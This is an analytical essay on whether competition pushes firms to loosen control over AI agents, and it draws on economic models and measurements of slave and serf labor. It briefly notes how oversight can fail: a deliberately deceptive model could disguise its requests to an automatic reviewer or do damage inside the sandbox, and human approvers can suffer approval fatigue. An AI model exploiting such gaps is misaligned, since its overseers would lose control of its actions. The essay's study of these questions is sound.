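# Competitive Pressure to Loosen Control over AI Systems When Control Lowers Output

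## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and the companies that run them have to decide what an agent may do without asking. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which writes and runs software, works by default inside a closed-off area of the user's computer and asks for approval before doing anything outside it. Most of these requests are mundane, but the agent stops until someone answers. In April 2026 OpenAI added a mode in which a second AI agent answers instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside the company, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person under manual approval and 3 did under the new mode.

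Suppose one software firm keeps the manual mode and a rival switches to automatic checks. The first firm's agent stops whenever it needs approval and its user is away, while the rival's keeps working. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic faced this problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask before every file change and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use the check ship about 25% more proposed code changes, though people who chose the faster mode may already have been busier programmers.

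Several writers on AI risk argue that if tightly controlled AI systems produce less than autonomous ones, competition across the whole economy will push companies and governments to give up the controls. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines firms that check an AI's work carefully at first and then, after months without a correction, drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Neither paper tests the claim, since Hendrycks presents his story as hypothetical and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the disadvantage.

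The claim holds only if four things are true together:

1. Control lowers output. The agent produces less under its limits than it would without them, or produces it later or at greater expense.
2. The loss exceeds what the controls are worth to the party that pays for them.
3. Competitors can exploit the difference, by taking customers, investment or power from whoever keeps the controls.
4. No law, liability rule, customer or agreement prevents it.

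The claim fails in any market where one of these steps is false. A reader who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance. The steps also need different evidence. Timing an agent with and without approvals can show that control lowers output, but not that the owner gains by loosening it, because the owner may value the protection that approvals give.

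### Kinds of control, loosening and release

A constrained agent is an AI system that acts on its own only within limits, and different limits impose different burdens. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests or respect certain rules, and most of the burden of training comes before anyone uses the model. Approvals make the agent wait for a decision. Restricted access removes options altogether, for instance by cutting the agent off from the internet. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats access and approval as separate layers, with access determining what Codex can technically do and approval determining when it must ask. Monitoring lets the agent proceed while a person or another program watches and steps in if something looks wrong.

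The power to shut down an AI system has almost no downside until someone uses it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a shutdown would do more harm as people come to depend on what the systems produce, because it would cut off livelihoods. The paper treats this as part of a wider slide into dependence. An owner could then formally keep the power to shut a system down but find the consequences too severe to use it.

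Competition may threaten some kinds of control more than others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread the way earlier technologies did, regard human approval of every action as an extreme case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that such approval will either become a rubber stamp or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They are more hopeful about periodic audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each actor only the access its task requires. If they are right, competition could eliminate step-by-step approval but leave most other controls in place.

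Loosening means removing or weakening a limit while the AI remains its owner's property. A company that lets its coding agent run overnight has loosened control and can restore the limit the next morning. Release means giving up ownership or the right to shut the system down. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a form of release in which AI systems with human-level abilities would hold property, make enforceable contracts and have basic protection against threats and harm. An owner who loosens control keeps whatever extra the agent produces. Because release gives up title to that output, Salib and Goldstein suggest compensating developers with a share of the AI's earnings. Evidence that loosening is profitable is therefore weak evidence that release would be.

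### What control costs

The alignment tax is the performance, time or money lost by training a system to behave as intended. The control tax is the output, time or money lost by supervising and restricting the system while it runs, such as the hours an agent waits, the wages of the person who reviews its work, and the computing power that an automatic checker uses.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where aligning a system loses no performance, to a maximum tax, where it loses all of it. Developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned version if there is no tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

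A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. If the original model scores Z on a task and the aligned model scores lower, Leike proposes measuring the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to score Z. A model that must always answer twice, so that the user can keep the better answer, has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment work, such as paying people to rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release. Leike recalls that alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and that the same process later took three months.

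The performance tax can also be negative, when alignment training improves a model's results. Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training, because those were hard to steer. Competition favors this form of control because it raises the value of the output.

Supervision is more likely to lower output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, observes that oversight, even when it works, can undercut the main reason for buying an agent, which is its ability to work alone. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and a bottleneck in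 review does not show how much a firm would gain by reviewing less.

### Who pays and who benefits

A control that lowers output may add almost no safety, and Anthropic's evidence for its new default suggests that this was often true of human approval. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But if the result is even roughly right, replacing the human approver made the agent faster without making it less safe against that kind of accident. Such a change is poor evidence that competition drives out valuable controls.

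Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless, or could do damage inside the closed-off area, which the reviewer doesn't check.

Errors also hurt the firms that make them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Amazon may be an example. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that after four serious failures of Amazon's retail website in one week, a senior executive wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon disputes much of this account. It attributes only one of the incidents to an AI tool, saying that an engineer followed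 the tool's outdated advice, and denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

The second step of the claim is about private efficiency. Economists call an arrangement privately efficient when it is the most profitable one for the owner, counting only the costs that the owner bears. It therefore matters who the owner is. In a principal–agent relationship, one party, the principal, wants work done and another, the agent, does it. Their aims may differ, and the principal often cannot see how hard or how carefully the agent works. A company's AI system and the programmer who uses it are both agents of the company in this sense. A programmer who switches off approvals finishes sooner, but the employer bears most of the loss if the AI leaks a customer database. So a firm can lose controls that it would prefer to keep, even counting only its own costs.

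### Rivals, outside costs and rules

A control that puts its user at a disadvantage survives if no rival can exploit that disadvantage. The disadvantage matters most when it affects the kind of competitiveness that decides the contest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes three ways one AI system can beat another. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals. Governments in a strategic struggle, for example, would want the shrewdest AI adviser at almost any price. Cost-competitiveness depends on the expense of building and running a system. If two agents fix the same bugs equally well, customers buy the cheaper one. Date-competitiveness depends on when the system arrives. If the first sufficiently capable AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive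 lead, a rival system twice as capable and half the price would still lose by coming 100 days later.

An agent that waits for approval is at a disadvantage mainly in cost and speed of work. A long period of alignment training hurts a developer most when the competition is over who finishes first. Kokotajlo adds that the gains from cutting ethical corners may be small, in which case they would decide the outcome only under extremely intense competition.

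Leike thinks commercial markets can be competitive enough to create this pressure, because business customers switch easily between language models and a developer with even a 10% disadvantage might lose many of them over time. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety restrictions. Competitors with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted, though Leike grants that the products differed in other ways too. He also points out that a control technique that greatly lowers performance is unattractive even without competition, since buyers value a weaker product less. A monopolist might loosen control for that reason alone, so a company's decision to loosen control does not establish that a rival forced it to.

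The remaining question is whether anything outside the market prevents owners from loosening control. The answer depends on externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the party who decides. An arrangement is socially efficient when it produces the largest surplus after counting everyone's costs. Let L be the value of the output that a control sacrifices, D the damage it spares the owner, and E the damage it spares everyone else. The owner gains by dropping the control when L is greater than D, but society gains only when L is greater than D + E.

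If L were $100,000, D were $60,000 and E were $90,000, the owner would gain $40,000 by dropping the control, but society as a whole would lose $50,000. A liability rule that charged the owner for the harm to others would lead it to keep the control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to cut safety were common in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment factories because companies could push the costs onto workers and customers, and that the races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. They attribute much of the failure of Cruise, a self-driving car company that deployed more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, to the loss of its license. They accept that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a harm to a product there and regulators were slow.

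A rule may also preserve a control in form only. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's outputs. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. A firm under competitive pressure could keep a person approving requests but give them no time to think, and an inspector who checked only that the person was present would find nothing wrong.

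Much of this is conjecture about technology that is a few years old, so we look to the history of coerced labor. This is work that owners and states obtained by force or threat, through slavery, serfdom and forced contracts. Whether it was profitable has no bearing on whether it was wrong. But its history is the longest record of owners choosing how tightly to control capable workers who had their own aims and whose effort was hard to observe. Salib and Goldstein use that record to argue that coerced labor often enriched the people who controlled it while leaving the rest of society poorer. If so, owners had good reason to keep control even where it lowered total output.

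## Economic models of when coercing workers pays

Adam Smith thought owners generally lost money by coercing workers. In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argues that people who can own nothing have no interest except "to eat as much, and to labour as little as possible", so an owner can make them produce more than their own keep only by violence. He concludes that their work ends up costing more than any other kind, even though it seems to cost only their food and clothing.

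Smith thought slavery was common because people love to domineer and will pay for the pleasure wherever the law and the profits of the crop allow it. He thought sugar and tobacco were profitable enough to cover the expense, but corn was not. On this account, an owner who cared only about money would free his workers. Later economists mostly assume an owner who cares only about money, and they find that he would often keep his workers enslaved.

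### Scarce labor and free land

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the MIT economist Evsey Domar (1969) explains coercion by the price of free labor. He starts from a country with more good land than its people can farm. Anyone there can start a farm and keep everything it produces, so nobody will work for an employer for less. An employer who pays that much has nothing left over. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. A government that wants to support a landowning class while land is plentiful therefore has to stop the peasants from leaving.

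His main case is Russia, where peasants were free before about 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The Muscovite state was fighting long wars and could not raise enough tax to pay its soldiers, so it gave them land instead. Its conquests along the Volga drew peasants away from the center, and landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The magnates could attract workers with privileges and protection, so they favored free movement. The soldiers could not match these offers and wanted the movement stopped. As the magnates lost power, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

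Domar also worked out when an owner would free his slaves. Let Pf and Ps be what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf the free worker's wage and Ws the cost of keeping a slave alive. The owner refuses to free anyone unless

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

Suppose a free worker would produce $100 a year and a slave produces $70, while the free wage is $80 and a slave's keep costs $30. Freeing the slave and hiring him at the free wage would raise the country's output by $30, but it would raise the owner's labor costs by $50, leaving him $20 poorer. A profit-seeking owner would therefore keep his slaves even if Smith was right that free people work better.

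Economic growth doesn't reliably change whether coercion pays, because the same machines and skills that make free workers more productive also raise their wages. The cotton gin, for example, made American slavery more profitable. Domar thinks slavery is more certain to end in a poor, crowded country without technical progress, because population growth pushes the free wage down toward subsistence until owning workers saves no money over hiring them.

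Domar admits that his hypothesis has a large gap, because it does not explain what governments do. Plentiful land gives landowners a motive for coercion, but only a government can make coercion possible. The American North had plenty of land but became a region of family farms. The Black Death made labor scarce in Western Europe after 1348, yet serfdom did not return to England, and Domar concedes that his hypothesis is of little help there.

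Landlords may also lose rental income by enslaving people. Conning and Kevane (2005), in *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, present a numerical version of Domar's argument in which landlords can seize half the peasants and force them to do manual work, but cannot force them to use their farming skills. Rents then fall because fewer skilled farmers want to rent land. In their example, landlords earn more from free tenants and laborers unless there are more than about 1.25 units of land for each unit of labor. This comparison leaves out the cost of guards and of catching runaways, which would make coercion less profitable.

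Landlords in the same example earn even more than they would under slavery if they leave workers legally free but agree not to compete for them. With one unit of land per unit of labor, each landlord earns 19 units of output when landlords bid against each other. If they instead divide the peasants among themselves and offer each one a take-it-or-leave-it lease with compulsory labor, each landlord earns 32.65. Total output is the same in both cases. An owner who gives up coercion may therefore lose little if workers have nowhere better to go.

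### How much coercion an employer chooses

In Domar's account, the government decides whether workers are free, and the owner takes that decision as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, instead let each employer choose how much coercion to use. In their principal–agent model, the employer can see whether the work succeeded but not how hard the worker tried.

The employer moves first and chooses a level of coercion, g. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call g "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. Coercion costs the employer ηχ(g), where χ(g) rises more and more steeply as g grows, and η measures how expensive coercion is in that society. Legal slavery, for example, makes η low.

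At the same time, the employer offers a contract. The worker gets pay w₁ and punishment p₁ if the work succeeds, and pay w₀ and punishment p₀ if it fails. None of these can be negative, because the worker has no money to hand over.

The worker then accepts or refuses. Refusing is worth ū − g, where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative and g is the harm the employer inflicts before the worker gets away. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level a, between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of c(a). The worker succeeds with probability a, and a success yields x units of a product that sells at price P.

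The employer maximizes expected profit:

a(Px − w₁) − (1 − a)w₀ − ηχ(g)

Two constraints apply. The participation constraint requires that accepting be at least as good for the worker as refusing:

a(w₁ − p₁) + (1 − a)(w₀ − p₀) − c(a) ≥ ū − g

The incentive constraint requires that a be the effort the worker would actually choose under the contract. In other words, of all possible effort levels ã, a must be the one that maximizes

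ã(w₁ − p₁) + (1 − ã)(w₀ − p₀) − c(ã)

The employer gains nothing by paying for failure or punishing success, so w₀ and p₁ are zero. The worker then raises effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it brings in, which happens when w₁ + p₀ = c′(a). Punishment costs the employer nothing in this model, so the employer uses it to push the worker down to the point where accepting is only just as good as refusing. The participation constraint then holds exactly, and combining the two conditions gives the pay for a success:

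w₁ = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

One more unit of g lowers this pay by one unit. But the employer pays it only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a, so the expected saving is a. The employer adds coercion until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

a = ηχ′(g)

When a contract punishes failure, effort and coercion are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. An employer who wants hard work has to pay out often, and so gains more from coercion, which reduces each payment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the contract almost always punishes failure.

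Let χ(g) = g²/2 and η = 1. Then χ′(g) = g, so the employer sets g equal to a. When a is 0.4, the employer chooses g = 0.4, which saves 0.16 in expected pay and costs 0.08, for a net gain of 0.08. When a is 0.8, the employer chooses g = 0.8, which saves 0.64 and costs 0.32, for a net gain of 0.32. Doubling the chance of success therefore doubles the coercion and quadruples the employer's net gain from it.

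Cheaper coercion also increases effort, because it lowers the employer's cost of inducing it. Coerced workers therefore work harder than they would if coercion were banned, which is the opposite of what Smith expected. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result holds only if the employer cannot observe effort. If the employer could dictate effort, coercion would still reduce pay, but the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the price of the product or on the worker's alternatives.

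### Who gains from coercion

Coercion makes workers work harder, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that it always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. Each unit of g lowers the worker's well-being by a full unit but saves the employer only a, which is less than one, and the employer also has to pay for the guns. If coercion is cheap enough, it even raises effort past the point where the extra output is worth the strain.

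A worked example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the cost of effort is c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a, which fits the model's assumptions, ū is 0.3, and a success is worth 5.11. The employer then chooses effort a = 0.8 and coercion g = 0.8. A ban on coercion would reduce effort to about 0.77 and output by 4%. The employer would lose about 0.31 and the worker would gain 0.80, so the employer has good reason to resist the ban even though the two would be better off in total.

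If a success were worth only 1.08, the same employer would choose a = 0.4 and g = 0.4. The worker would earn 0.41 for a success, compared with 1.11 in the first case, but would be better off because the threat would be half as large. High pay is therefore poor evidence that coerced workers were well treated. It also follows that when employers can trade slaves, they tend to end up with the most productive employers, who coerce the most.

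The welfare result depends on whether employers can change what a worker gets by refusing the job. In Michael Chwe's 1990 model, they can punish workers but cannot change this, and coercion usually raises efficiency. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that forcing people into jobs they would otherwise refuse is the essence of coerced labor. That is surely right for slavery and serfdom, but Chwe's assumption may fit better for punishments inside a job that someone took freely.

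When workers have better alternatives (a higher ū), effort is more expensive to induce, so the employer asks for less of it and uses less coercion. If ū in the first case rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the worker would gain about 0.73, slightly more than the 0.7 increase in ū. Coerced workers therefore have an incentive to learn skills that other employers value and to avoid skills useful only to their present employer. They may also gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment, because employers use more coercion when the workplace is more productive.

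Scarce labor can strengthen or weaken coercion, depending on which of these two forces is larger. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, as Domar argued. But it also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which makes coercion less profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that scarcity after the Black Death greatly improved the alternatives of Western European peasants. In Eastern Europe, there were fewer and weaker towns to flee to, and Western buyers wanted the grain, so serfdom grew harsher as the population fell.

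This reconciles Domar's hypothesis with its worst counterexample but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because either outcome now fits. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, measured the net effect of labor scarcity using records of 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker had more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Studying a single serf society helps separate the effect of scarcity from differences in law and politics, but it leaves open how far the result applies where serfs could escape more easily.

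### Effort, care and the cost of watching

The worker in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model supplies only effort, but many jobs also require care. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that the threat of pain is effective at making people work hard at tasks like digging and hauling, but that fear makes them worse at delicate work. People who resent their treatment may also damage what they handle. Owners therefore did best to use close supervision and pain for simple, strenuous work and ordinary rewards for careful work.

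The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit the pattern. In the late colonial period, forced laborers there carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock face were all free. Galleys are a less obvious example. The best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers, even though rowing looks like pure effort, and fleets sometimes used free crews.

Fenoaltea also compares how much damage a slave could do in America and in ancient Rome. He estimates that American slaves in 1860 worked with about $200 of easily damaged property each, a quarter of the average slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements were worth about as much as the slaves, even if every worker had four dependents. An overseer can see at once that a gang has stopped hoeing, but he may not discover a badly pruned vine until harvest. Fenoaltea thinks this is why closely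 supervised gangs did worse on ancient estates than in the Americas.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern without appealing to psychology. Careful jobs usually require skills that take time to learn, and coerced workers never acquire them because becoming more valuable to the employer would only bring more coercion. In Fenoaltea's account, workers have the skills, but fear or resentment spoils their work. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the historical cases because most jobs that needed care also needed skill.

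Supervising workers is itself expensive, but Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, first assumes that a slave owner can do it at no cost. Free people give up some income for rest and a bearable pace. The owner gets no benefit from a slave's comfort, so he drives the slave harder than any free person would choose to work. Slaves therefore produce more per worker than free people, but they also need more food to sustain that output.

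Barzel then adds the cost of policing. The owner stops supervising when another hour would cost more than the extra output is worth, so some shirking remains. Sometimes paying a slave for good work is cheaper than watching him. Owners also policed consumption. They handed out food and clothing instead of money because slaves might spend money on things that reduced their output. One plantation manager sold flour to slaves below cost so that they would buy it instead of whiskey.

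Where policing cost too much, some owners let slaves find their own work and look after themselves in return for an annual fee. These owners loosened control without freeing the slaves, and keeping ownership made the fee easier to collect. Barzel notes that most slaves eagerly accepted the arrangement when offered it.

Selling slaves their freedom outright created a further problem, because a slave who hoped to buy himself could lower the price by working badly. Barzel describes a man who was expected to earn $150 a year for an estate but brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. When the executor offered him his freedom for about $400, he soon earned most of the money by working extra hours in a tobacco factory. An owner who expected slaves to work badly to lower their price might refuse all such sales, including those that would have been profitable.

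Barzel's account also affects how to interpret comparisons of slave and free farms. If owners kept slaves only in the activities where coercion paid, the farms that still used slaves would look productive even if coercion lowered output in most other kinds of work. High productivity on those farms would be weak evidence of what coercion would do elsewhere.

### Expensive workers in large numbers

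Coercion could also be profitable by letting a farm grow, even if each coerced worker was a poor bargain. *Slavery, the Supply of Agricultural Labor, and the Industrialization of the South* (Fleisig, 1976) assumes that slavery's only effect was to relieve the individual farmer's labor shortage. A southern farmer with money or credit could buy as many workers as he could use, while a northern farmer had only his family and the few hands he could hire. In 2020, the economist Suresh Naidu restated the argument as a trade-off in which coerced labor was expensive but an owner could scale it up.

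Suppose a farmer must offer higher wages to attract more workers and must pay them all the same. Ten workers will come for $100 a year each, and twenty will come for $200 each. A slave costs $150 a year, including the purchase price spread over a working life. Ten free workers then cost $1,000 a year and ten slaves cost $1,500, while twenty free workers cost $4,000 and twenty slaves cost $3,000. It is therefore less expensive for a small farmer to hire free workers and for a large planter to buy slaves, even if slaves and free workers produce exactly the same amount.

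Fleisig used the argument to explain why the South stayed agricultural. A northern farmer who couldn't find more workers bought machines, which gave inventors a market. A planter could expand without machines, so southerners had less reason to invent them and more reason to keep money and talent in farming. Northern and southern farms differed in the ways he predicted. But in most of his comparisons, the presence of slavery accounted for only a modest part of the variation between states, and he did not test whether regional prices could explain the differences.

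Here too, an arrangement that suits each owner may be bad for the region. Measuring output per worker can also fail to reveal why an owner uses coercion, since the reason may be the size of the workforce.

### When an owner gains by loosening control

Domar's test leaves out the cost of policing, but it is easy to add. If K is what an owner spends each year on supervising and guarding a slave, including losses from sabotage, then freeing the slave pays when

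Pf − Wf > Ps − Ws − K

In the earlier example, an employer makes $20 from a free worker, and an owner makes $40 from a slave before paying the policing cost, K. Releasing the slave is more profitable only if K is more than $20.

Loosening control can be profitable even when release is not, because an owner who keeps title does not have to pay the free wage. Suppose the same slave, left to organize the work himself, would produce $90 and keep $40 of it. The owner would receive $50, minus the cost of preventing escape. That is more than he would get from close supervision ($40, minus a larger policing cost) or from release ($20). An owner in this position would loosen control but oppose abolition.

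The models suggest that loosening control should pay when the work needs care or initiative, when the worker has skills that an overseer can't compel, and when the owner can judge the result without watching the process. Close control should pay when the work is simple and one overseer can watch many workers. For release to pay, free wages must also be low compared with what free workers produce, perhaps because labor is abundant or because employers have agreed not to compete for it.

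Models cannot establish how often these conditions held. Smith assumes that a slave does as little as possible, Barzel assumes that an owner can force a slave to do more work than a free person would tolerate, and each draws valid conclusions from his assumption. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion raises effort, but the coercion they model is the threat that keeps a worker in the job. They do not model how closely the employer supervises, so their finding does not show that supervising every step raises output.

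Their model also leaves out competition for customers between coercive employers and firms that hire free workers, so it can't show whether one kind of firm would drive out the other. And it takes the cost of coercion as given, although slaveholders used courts, patrols and legislation to keep it low. Domar's test depends on the size of the gap between Pf and Ps, which has to come from farm records.

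## Measured output on slave plantations

*Time on the Cross* (1974), by the American economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, is the best-known attempt to measure the gap between slave and free output. They concluded that Southern agriculture in 1860 was about 35% more efficient than Northern agriculture, and that slave plantations accounted for most of the difference. Many historians had believed that Southern agriculture was less efficient. Other economists tried to reproduce the calculation, and the argument over it lasted for decades.

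Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that owning slaves was profitable. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, puts the average return at 6% to 8% a year, about the same as other investments. But profit is poor evidence of productivity, because buyers based the price of a slave on what they expected to earn from the slave's labor. If slave labor had become less productive, slave prices would have fallen until buying slaves was profitable again.

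### How the index works

Output per worker can mislead when farms differ in land and equipment. Fogel and Engerman therefore used total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted index of labor, land and capital. Watkins, in *Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's Time on the Cross*, explains their version, which multiplies the inputs together:

G = Q / (Lᵃ × Tᵇ × Kᶜ)

Q is output, L is labor, T is land and K is capital, such as tools. The exponents a, b and c are weights that reflect each input's share of farm income. Dividing one region's G by the other's gives their relative efficiency.

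The output figures came from the 1860 census, which recorded the 1859 harvest. Only Southern farms grew cotton, so Fogel and Engerman converted every product into dollars at a single set of national prices. For comparisons within the South, they used a sample of 5,229 farms and plantations in the cotton region. The sample included each slave's age and sex, so they could count a child or an old person as a fraction of a full field hand.

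Suppose a Northern farm has 2 workers, land worth $2,000 and equipment worth $500, and produces $500 of grain and meat. A plantation has 20 workers, land worth $10,000 and equipment worth $2,500. It produces 80 bales of cotton at $40 each and $1,800 of corn, for a total of $5,000. Let the weights be 0.6 for labor, 0.25 for land and 0.15 for capital. The plantation has ten times the labor and five times the land and equipment, so its combined inputs are larger by a factor of

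10^0.6 × 5^0.25 × 5^0.15 ≈ 7.6

Its output is ten times as large. Dividing 10 by 7.6 gives 1.32, so the index rates the plantation 32% more efficient.

If cotton sold for $30 a bale instead of $40, the plantation's output would be worth $4,200 and its advantage would shrink to 11%, though nobody on either farm had worked differently. A harvest of 60 bales at $40 would have the same effect.

Fogel and Engerman calculated that Southern farms without slaves were 9% more productive than Northern farms, and that slave farms were 40% more productive. Within the South, slave farms were therefore 28% more productive than free farms. Slave plantations in the older Southern states were 19% more productive than Northern farms, and those in the newer states were 53% more productive.

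Fogel and Engerman credited these results to good management and the diligence of the slaves, and they thought owners motivated them largely with rewards. Using one plantation's records, they estimated an average of 0.7 whippings per hand per year. According to Weiss's review of the book's reception, the historian Herbert Gutman found errors in the count and calculated from the same records that a whipping took place every four or five days. Workers who saw whippings that often could feel threatened without being whipped themselves.

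### Prices, crops and land

The historian Thomas Haskell objected in The New York Review of Books in 1974 that the index could not support any conclusion about diligence. If a Southern farm grows $800 of cotton per worker and a Northern farm with similar land and equipment grows $400 of wheat per worker, the index rates the Southern farm twice as efficient, even though the reason may be high demand for cotton. Haskell suggested that Turkish opium growers with primitive methods might likewise outscore scientifically trained American wheat farmers. Domar, whose theory of serfdom centered on scarce labor, had formulated this version of the index and called it the "Residual" to discourage people from reading too much into it.

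Haskell also thought his explanation fitted the regional figures better. Slaves were unlikely to have become more diligent when their owners moved them from Virginia to Mississippi, but Mississippi was a much better place to grow cotton.

Fogel and Engerman later abandoned their claim about the quality of slave labor but kept defending the calculation. In 2003, Fogel conceded that the calculation had not shown that planters managed better or that slaves worked better.

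Haskell's objection applies less to the comparison within the South, since slave and free farms there could sell cotton at the same price. But the farms grew different amounts of it. The economist Gavin Wright found that slave farms had no productivity advantage over free farms once he held the mix of crops constant, and that large plantations had none over small ones. He also pointed out that cotton yields were unusually high in 1859 while the price held steady, and argued that no other year would have made the South look better. Schaefer, using census data on harvests, also found that adjusting for the crop year removes much of slave farms' measured advantage.

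Fogel replied that a productivity advantage appeared once a farm had more than 15 slaves, which he took as a sign that large plantations organized work differently. Wright's comparison seems the better test of whether coercion made people more productive at growing a given crop. But it may understate what the owner gained, because if hired workers were scarce, as Fleisig argued, owning slaves may have allowed a planter to grow so much cotton.

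Paul David and Peter Temin, two other economists, objected to valuing output in dollars at all. A farm's revenue shows how much its land, labor and equipment earned, but not whether the farm used them more efficiently than one growing a different crop. They argued that even a perfectly accurate index based on revenue could not compare the skill or effort of people working in such different conditions. Fogel and Engerman maintained that revenue was a meaningful measure of the advantage. Revenue is what an owner cares about, but it can rise without any improvement in the work.

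David and Temin also questioned the figures for land. Northern farmland was probably more expensive partly because it was closer to railroads, which governments had subsidized. Counting that extra value as an input makes Northern farms look less productive. In the invented example, if $500 of the Northern farm's $2,000 land value comes from a nearby railroad, leaving it out reduces the plantation's advantage from 32% to 23%.

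Fogel and Engerman tried to correct for location in 1977. David and Temin replied that the correction had removed land from the calculation, and Fogel and Engerman answered that their critics had asked for this. Sutch, who had helped write a book attacking *Time on the Cross*, says that David and Temin had not. By then the two sides were arguing about how to repair the index, though one of them thought it could not answer the question.

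### Hours, effort and the gang system

The index measures labor by the number of workers, not by how long or how hard they worked. Wright argued that Fogel and Engerman also gave too little weight to women's field work. If the plantation in the example used 10% more labor than the records showed, its advantage would fall from 32% to 25%.

Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch attributed the fall in Southern farm output after the Civil War to freed people spending less time at work. The sociologist John Clegg, replying to Baptist's *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, a blog post on cotton picking, calls their study the best on the decline. If they are right, plantations had produced more partly because owners made the same number of people work more hours.

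Fogel argued instead that slaves on large plantations worked fewer hours than free farmers but worked much harder in each hour. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that he used this intensity to explain why total factor productivity was 39% higher on plantations with the gang system than on free farms. In his account, owners allowed long breaks and free Sundays because nobody could keep up the pace without them.

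In both accounts the extra output came from extra labor, so the disagreement matters less than it may seem. When an index measures labor by the number of people, longer days and faster work appear as greater efficiency. Barzel's model predicts this kind of overwork.

Owners also put a larger share of people to work. Watkins reports that about two-thirds of the people on plantations were in the labor force, compared with one-third of the free population. Owners gave jobs to children and the elderly and ran nurseries so that mothers could return to the fields. This raised output per resident even where it did not raise output per worker.

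Fogel and Engerman argued that planters kept up the pace through the gang system. They described a group of slaves with hoes clearing weeds from the rows of cotton while a second group followed with plows. The hoe hands had to stay ahead of the plows and the plow hands had to keep up, so each group put pressure on the other. Drivers moved between them, urging them on and checking the work. Hoeing and plowing are the sort of simple, strenuous work that Fenoaltea thought best suited to force.

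Sutch objects that this description is largely imagined. Fogel and Engerman quoted the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who toured the South in the 1850s, but Sutch says the passages describe slaves working under the threat of the whip, not groups of workers setting each other's pace. Wright thinks planters were already giving up the gang system by 1840. Olmstead and Rhode went through hundreds of plantation journals and cotton books and found almost no one praising the gang system's productivity.

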